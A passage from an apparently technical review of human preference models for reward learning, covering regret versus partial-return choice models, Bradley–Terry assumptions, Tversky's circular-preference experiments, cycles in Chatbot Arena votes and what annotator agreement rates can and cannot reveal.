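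The table shows the share of answers that an error-free version of the target model predicted correctly.

| Change | Target score | People (changed, control) | Control | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on screen | Partial return | 39, 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Score on screen | Regret | 43, 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training, same game | Partial return | 10, 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training, same game | Regret | 10, 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
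| Training, new game | Partial return | 10, 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, new game | Regret | 10, 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Question | Partial return | 9, 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Question | Regret | 9, 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |

In all four control groups, regret predicted more answers than partial return did. This agrees with the 2022 study, although some of the difference may arise because three-move clips often have equal partial returns.

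Training in partial return carried over to the spaceship game, but training in regret did not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue was the reason. People trained in regret found it harder to stay focused (an average of 2.4 on a seven-point scale, against 1.2 for those trained in partial return) and rated their own ability to work out the score lower (4.6 against 6.0). But regret training also had little room to improve the match, since the control group already matched regret 73% of the time and no group in the table exceeded 76%. People trained in regret agreed more with the rule they had learned, at 6.6 out of 7, compared with 4.8 for partial return.

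After training, the question on the screen changed from which path people preferred to which had the highest "score so far", or the highest possible final score. The 75% is therefore closer to a measure of how well people calculate than of what they want. The groups were also small. Ten people gave about 50 answers each, and the significance tests overstate the certainty because they treat these as about 500 independent observations. In the same-game training experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues excluded people unevenly, removing 9 of 19 from the control group but only 1 of 11 from the regret group.

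In the game with random tunnels, changing the question did not move answers significantly towards the intended score. The question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to draw attention to the change in expected return, but it moved answers significantly towards regret.

Closer agreement between people and the learner's model usually led to better policies, but there was one exception. In the delivery game, people trained in partial return gave answers that matched the partial-return learner far better than the control group's did, yet their answers produced worse policies. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to partial return's identifiability problems. Plausibly, the control group's answers contained some information about what would follow each clip, and training removed it. Training people to follow a choice model helps only if answers under that model contain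 the information the learner needs.

### Objections to the regret model

The regret model assumes that viewers know what optimal behaviour would have been. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this and designed their delivery game so that bad moves are easy to spot but the best route is usually hard to find. Regret still predicted participants' choices better than partial return did. But participants could see the whole map and had just practised the rules. Someone watching a robot arm or an expert chess game may have a poor idea of which moves are good, and the errors caused by their misconceptions would not average out. Marklund and Van Roy's *bootstrapped return* model relaxes the assumption by adding the viewer's own estimate of future return, which need not be the optimal value, to the partial return.

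A second assumption is that people reward good decisions over good luck. Knox and colleagues expect that people can judge by either one, depending on the training and the interface. Their human data can't be used to test which one people judge by, because nothing in the delivery game was random, so regret was indistinguishable from the change in expected return.

The tasks also favoured regret in ways that may not hold for other tasks. A three-move clip leaves out most of a 50-point run, so the value of the final position matters a great deal. If both clips run from the same start to the end of the task and nothing is random, partial return and regret give identical predictions, so longer clips should narrow the gap between them. The learner had only six reward weights to fit, and participants applied a reward that the experimenters had taught them instead of judging by their own values.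 All three papers come from overlapping groups of authors using closely related grid games. They provide good evidence that people consider more than the rewards in a clip, but weaker evidence that regret is the right formula outside these games.

### Simulated teachers that sum rewards

A simulated teacher that sums rewards can misrepresent how people compare clips in a way that adjusting $\beta$, the error rate or the tie threshold won't correct. Even B-Pref's short-memory teacher, which weights the rewards within a clip unequally, ignores what happens after the clip ends.

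The harm done by using a simulated teacher that sums rewards probably depends on how the task assigns reward. In a walking task that rewards speed at every step, a clip with a high return usually shows good walking. But a robot that walks well for 45 steps and then trips can score 45 points, while one that gets up from the floor as quickly as possible scores perhaps 10. The teacher prefers the robot that trips, though many people would not. In tasks that subtract a point per move or give reward only at the goal, most short clips have equal returns, so the teacher declares ties or guesses where a person would often have a clear preference.

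A regret teacher is a practical alternative in many benchmarks because experimenters often train an agent on the true reward anyway, as a reference for the final score, and could approximate regrets from that agent's value estimates. Dong and colleagues' teacher already does this for single actions. A fair comparison between a regret teacher and one that sums rewards would match their error rates and include clips that end at different times. Otherwise, a learner that assumes partial return may fail with both teachers because of the undetermined constant, and the experimenter would wrongly attribute the failure to the choice of score.

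## Whether recorded human comparisons fit the model

Researchers can use recorded choices to check several of BTL's assumptions without knowing anyone's true reward. This requires enough answers to the right pairs, and most datasets have too few to test every assumption.

### The noise curve

The logistic shape of the noise curve is one of the hardest assumptions to check. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* reports that BTL and probit fits are usually very similar in practice, citing Chambers and Cox (1967) and Stern (1992). Stern (1990), in *A Continuum of Paired Comparisons Models*, had already placed the two models at opposite ends of the family of curves described earlier, an idea that came from contests in which players score points. If both ends fit equally well, ordinary data can't show which curve in the family is right.

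Xing analyses a subset of votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare replies from two language models. Each pair of models in this subset has about 200 votes on average, and the most lopsided pair has log-odds of about 1.8, or a win rate of 86%. A probit curve that matches BTL at log-odds of 1 predicts a win rate less than one percentage point higher for that pair. This difference is too small to detect with 200 votes, which give a standard error of 2.5 points.

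The similarity between the model and recorded human votes supports the model only within the range of the data. Simulated teachers in robot tasks often use $\beta = 1$ to compare clips whose returns differ by 5 or 10 points. The human votes provide no evidence about how often people err at gaps that large.

### Tversky's gambles

If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no model that gives each option a single score can explain those preferences under any of the noise curves discussed so far.

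Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, tried to produce circular preferences with five gambles. From A to E, the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 in equal steps, while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. Participants saw the prize as a number but the chance only as the black part of a disc, which made a single step in the chance hard to see. Tversky expected some people to ignore this small difference between neighbouring gambles and choose the larger prize. Between A and E, he expected them to notice the difference and choose E, which was also worth more on average.

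Eighteen Harvard undergraduates attended a screening session, and the eight who showed signs of this pattern came back once a week for five weeks. Each chose between the gambles in every pair 20 times, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier answers harder to remember. For six of the eight, the majority choices formed a cycle, always in the predicted direction. The table shows how often the first participant chose the gamble in the row over the gamble in the column.

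| | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 70% | 45% | 15% |
| B | | 85% | 65% | 40% |
| C | | | 80% | 60% |
| D | | | | 85% |

The log-odds around the cycle from A to B, C, D, E and back to A sum to 7.7, with a standard error of about 1.3, but BTL requires them to sum to zero. Each gamble won between 46% and 54% of its comparisons overall, so a BTL fit gives all five nearly the same score and predicts no split more uneven than 56 to 44. A simulated teacher built from that fit would answer almost at random, whereas the real person chose the same gamble at least 80% of the time in four of the ten pairs.

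In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants described by their intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. Tversky screened 36 students, kept 15 and asked them about each pair three times. He counted the applicant a student chose at least twice as the preferred one. These preferences were circular (A over B, B over C, but C over A) in 31% of all sets of three applicants, and none of the students had noticed the circles. The best-fitting transitive probabilities would be expected to produce 20%, and coin flips 25%.

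Tversky explains circular preferences by supposing that people compare options one feature at a time. Suppose three chatbot replies contain four, three and two factual errors, and the replies with more errors are more pleasant to read. A labeller who ignores a difference of one error prefers the first reply to the second and the second to the third because of their style. But the same labeller prefers the third to the first, because a difference of two errors is too large to ignore. Tversky proves that when people add up advantages on three or more features, their preferences are guaranteed to be transitive only if each advantage is proportional to the difference on that feature. He thought people were more likely to judge options as wholes when they saw them one at a time.

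These experiments don't show how common circular preferences are, because Tversky selected participants who seemed prone to them. He wanted to know whether reliable circles could be produced at all. The number of people who met the screening criterion also depended on the spacing of the gambles. Of 36 other students, 13 met it with the original gambles, but only 6 did when the steps in the chance of winning were twice as large.

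### Changing preferences or circular ones

In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argued that a cycle in majority choices doesn't prove that anyone had intransitive preferences. They describe an academic who teaches in three different buildings during the week and always meets her student at whichever of two places is closer to where she taught that day. Over a term she chooses place A over B, B over C and C over A, each two thirds of the time, although her ranking of the places by distance is transitive on any given day.

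Their *mixture model* allows a person's ranking to change from one answer to the next but requires every ranking to be transitive. It can still be wrong, because whenever a person ranks $x$ above $y$ and $y$ above $z$, they must also rank $x$ above $z$. The choice probabilities therefore satisfy

$$
P(x \succ z) \;\ge\; P(x \succ y) + P(y \succ z) - 1 .
$$

Tversky's first participant chose C over D 80% of the time and D over E 85% of the time, so the model requires at least 65% for C over E, but the participant chose C over E only 60% of the time. Five gambles give 20 such conditions, and this participant's percentages broke six of them. But each percentage comes from only 20 answers and has a standard error of around 10 points. Regenwetter and colleagues tested all the conditions together and found that the departures could easily be chance ($p = 0.34$). Only one of the eight participants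 departed significantly from the mixture model, and another was borderline. Regenwetter and colleagues also report that Iverson and Falmagne corrected Tversky's significance test in 1985 and found only one of his circles significant.

Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students. They converted the prizes to 2007 dollars and added two new sets of gambles, one with equal expected values and one with noncash prizes such as film rentals and coffee. One student's choices departed significantly from the mixture model in both cash sets, and no student's did in the noncash set. That makes two significant results in 54 tests, which is about what chance would produce.

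They estimate that their test would reject the mixture model 77% of the time when it is false. But they calculated this using choice probabilities drawn at random from all those the model rules out, and most of these are probably further from the model than the mild preference cycles Tversky predicted. *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, by Ranyard and Taylor, reviews six replications of the gambling experiment and describes a similar change over time, with early replications supporting Tversky and later work casting doubt on the evidence.

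BTL can fail whichever side is right, because it is only the special case of the mixture model in which Gumbel noise produces a new ranking for every answer. The first participant's choices, for example, fit the mixture model but are far from BTL. The academic is never inconsistent, but the log-odds of her choices sum to 2.1 around the circle, whereas BTL requires them to sum to zero.

The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If people's rankings change with their circumstances, a developer can give the learner a record of those circumstances, and it could then predict the academic's choices from the day of the week. But if people judge by a circular rule, no score will reproduce their choices, however much information about the situation the learner has.

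### Cycles in votes on chatbots

Testing the log-odds is stricter than testing whether majorities are transitive, because the log-odds can break BTL's cycle condition even when majorities are transitive. Xing started with 57,477 Arena votes on 64 language models, dropped the 31% that were ties, and kept pairs with at least 100 remaining votes. The largest connected group had 32 models, 74 pairs, 15,001 votes and 43 independent cycles.

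Xing split the observed log-odds into the part that BTL scores can reproduce and a cyclic remainder, and measured each by its weighted sum of squares. The cyclic part was 4.2% of the total. Some of this must be sampling noise, because even when votes follow BTL exactly, the observed log-odds will not sum to zero around every cycle. To estimate how much, Xing fitted a BTL model and used it to simulate 2,000 datasets, each with the same number of votes for each pair as the original. The cyclic part averaged 2.5% in these simulations and reached 4.2% in fewer than one in a hundred.

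The departure from BTL is therefore probably real but small. Using a single BTL score for each model raises the log loss by 0.0034 bits per vote, or about 0.0013 bits after a rough correction for sampling noise. The corrected figure corresponds to a typical error of about 0.09 in a pair's log-odds, or about 15 Elo points, such as predicting a 50% win rate when the true rate is 52%. If two models' scores are closer than that, their order may depend on which opponents they were compared with.

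The result depends somewhat on how the analyst handles ties. When Xing counted each tie as half a win for both models, the excess was no longer significant at the 5% level ($p = 0.06$), and it weakened further when pairs with few votes were included. Half-wins pull all the log-odds towards zero, which may hide a real effect. No single cycle of three models stood out, so the evidence is for many small departures.

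### Attention, voters or prompts

Uneven attention could explain the cyclic part. Xing acknowledges that the Arena data are consistent with this explanation but do not rule out others, because the votes also combine different people and prompts.

Variation among prompts could produce the pattern by itself. Suppose half the prompts are difficult, and on those model A is 2 points better than B and B is 2 points better than C. On the other half, such as greetings, all three models do equally well. All voters are attentive and agree on the values, and choices on any one prompt follow BTL. The pooled votes then have log-odds of 0.80 for A over B, 0.80 for B over C and 1.05 for A over C, but BTL requires 1.60 for A over C.

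*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* lets each model's score vary with the prompt and then averages the scores over prompts. If an analyst fitted such scores to the Arena votes and the cyclic excess disappeared, differences between prompts would be the likely cause. To test for differences between voters, the analyst would need many votes from each identified person. To test for attention, an experimenter could help some voters check the replies and see whether the log-odds change for pairs with well-hidden mistakes.

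There is currently no strong reason to prefer attention over the other two explanations. Arena prompts cover very different tasks, and voters presumably differ in taste and care, so all three causes probably contribute. Each would only have to be mild to produce a departure this small.

### People differ in how noisy they are

Xing also analyses an experiment by Tavares and colleagues in which the correct answer was known. Twenty-five participants saw two rotated bars and chose the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters set how much closer one bar was, on a scale from 0 to 3, and recorded 31,854 choices.

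A logistic curve with a slope of 1.14 describes the pooled choices, but individual slopes range from 0.45 to 2.70. At a gap of 1, the noisiest participant chose the better bar about 61% of the time and the most accurate about 94%. Participants averaged more than 1,200 choices each, so sampling noise can't explain this range. BTL with one $\beta$ for everyone is wrong for this task. The slopes don't show whether the noisier participants had worse eyesight, tried less hard or paid less attention.

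Differences of this size could explain part of the Arena result. Suppose half the voters were as noisy as the noisiest participant and the other half were as accurate as the most accurate one. Suppose also that three models were evenly spaced, so that each beat the next one down 68% of the time. The top model would then beat the bottom one 77% of the time, and the log-odds would sum to 0.23 around the cycle. A BTL fit would be wrong by about 0.08 in log-odds for each pair, close to the typical error in the Arena data. The effect would be much smaller if the models were closer together.

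Like the careful and careless labellers earlier, the voters in this example share one set of scores, and their pooled choices follow a valid noise curve. Xing's conclusion that the test rejects every scalar score is therefore slightly too broad. The test rejects only scores combined with a logistic curve. Probit would hardly help, because its curve is so close to the logistic one at these win rates, but a curve that flattens more at large gaps might.

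### What response times add

In the bar experiment, participants took an average of 2.2 seconds to answer when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest. Response times therefore contain information about the size of the gap. Xing estimates this information at 0.035 bits per answer, about a tenth of the 0.33 bits that a single choice contains about which bar is better.

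A single choice gives almost no information about the size of the gap. The better bar was equally likely to be on either side, so "left" is as likely an answer at a gap of 3 as at a gap of 1. Repeated choices can be used to estimate only the gap multiplied by the person's slope.

The bar experiment only indirectly supports Xing's proposal to use response times to tell real ties from unnoticed differences, because a larger gap between the bars was always easier to see. A labeller who misses a false claim in a fluent reply might hesitate as long as they would over a real tie, or might choose quickly and confidently. Testing this would require timing people on pairs with a large but well-hidden difference.

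Where participants looked also predicted what they chose. At the same quality gap, one extra second looking at a bar was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log-odds of choosing it, nearly as much as a full step in quality. This resembles the default leaning in Xing's model, but people may also look longer at a bar because they are about to choose it.

### What an agreement rate leaves open

Developers of language models often describe the quality of preference data by how often annotators agree. A rate like the 66% for people in AlpacaFarm could have several causes. The next table shows four cases in which any two people agree on 66% of pairs.

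| Why people disagree | Same person agrees with their own earlier answer | Ten people all agree |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs have a gap of 1.28, and people follow BTL with $\beta = 1$ | 66% | 9% |
| All gaps are large, but people answer at random 43% of the time | 66% | 9% |
| On every pair, 78% of people firmly prefer one reply and 22% the other | 100% | 9% |
| 32% of pairs are obvious, and the rest are coin flips | 66% | 32% |

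The right response to disagreement depends on its cause. If the options in a pair are close in value, a BTL learner can use the disagreement to estimate the difference. If annotators are careless, the developer should improve the instructions or the pay, or use a learning model with a lapse rate. If annotators want different things, more care will not make them agree more often, and the developer has to decide whose preferences should count. If most pairs have choice probabilities near one half, the developer should look for more informative pairs.

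Asking the same people again would identify firm disagreement, and collecting ten answers per pair would reveal a mixture of obvious pairs and coin flips. Neither would separate the first two cases, BTL choice and carelessness, because people choose the better reply 78% of the time in both. Separating those requires pairs with different gaps, because agreement rises with the gap under BTL, whereas careless people agree equally often on all pairs with large gaps. Real datasets probably contain all four kinds of disagreement, which makes them even harder to separate.

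Agreement rates are also hard to compare between datasets because researchers define them differently. If each person picks the more popular reply 74% of the time, one person agrees with the majority of three others on 66% of pairs, but with a single other person on only 62%. Dropping ties usually raises the rate because it removes the pairs people found hardest to decide.

### Why the same person rarely settles the question

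To test whether one labeller follows BTL, an experimenter would have to ask that person about the same pairs many times. Suppose the labeller errs 27% of the time however large the gap between two options, so that the log-odds sum to 1 around a cycle of three options. An 80% chance of detecting this would require about 120 answers per pair. Tversky's 20 answers per pair would reliably reveal only sums above about 2.4. Few people could read the same two chatbot replies 120 times without remembering their earlier answers.

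Pooling many people's answers gives enough comparisons to test the model, but it mixes answers from people who differ in their values and in how carefully they answer, and the answers often concern different prompts. The pooled data can show that BTL scores do not reproduce the votes, as in the Arena analysis, but they cannot show why this happens or which answers are mistakes.

When experimenters set the right answer, as in the bar experiment or the driving game, they can identify mistakes and measure how errors depend on the gap between the options. However, the results only cover people applying a standard they were given. Chatbot researchers could come closer to ordinary judgements by inserting a false statement into a good reply and asking people to compare the two versions. They would know which version is better, though not by how much, and could vary how hard the false statement is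 to notice. If labellers choose the correct version 90% of the time when the error is obvious and 55% when the same error is buried in a long paragraph, the drop is due to attention rather than a smaller difference in value.
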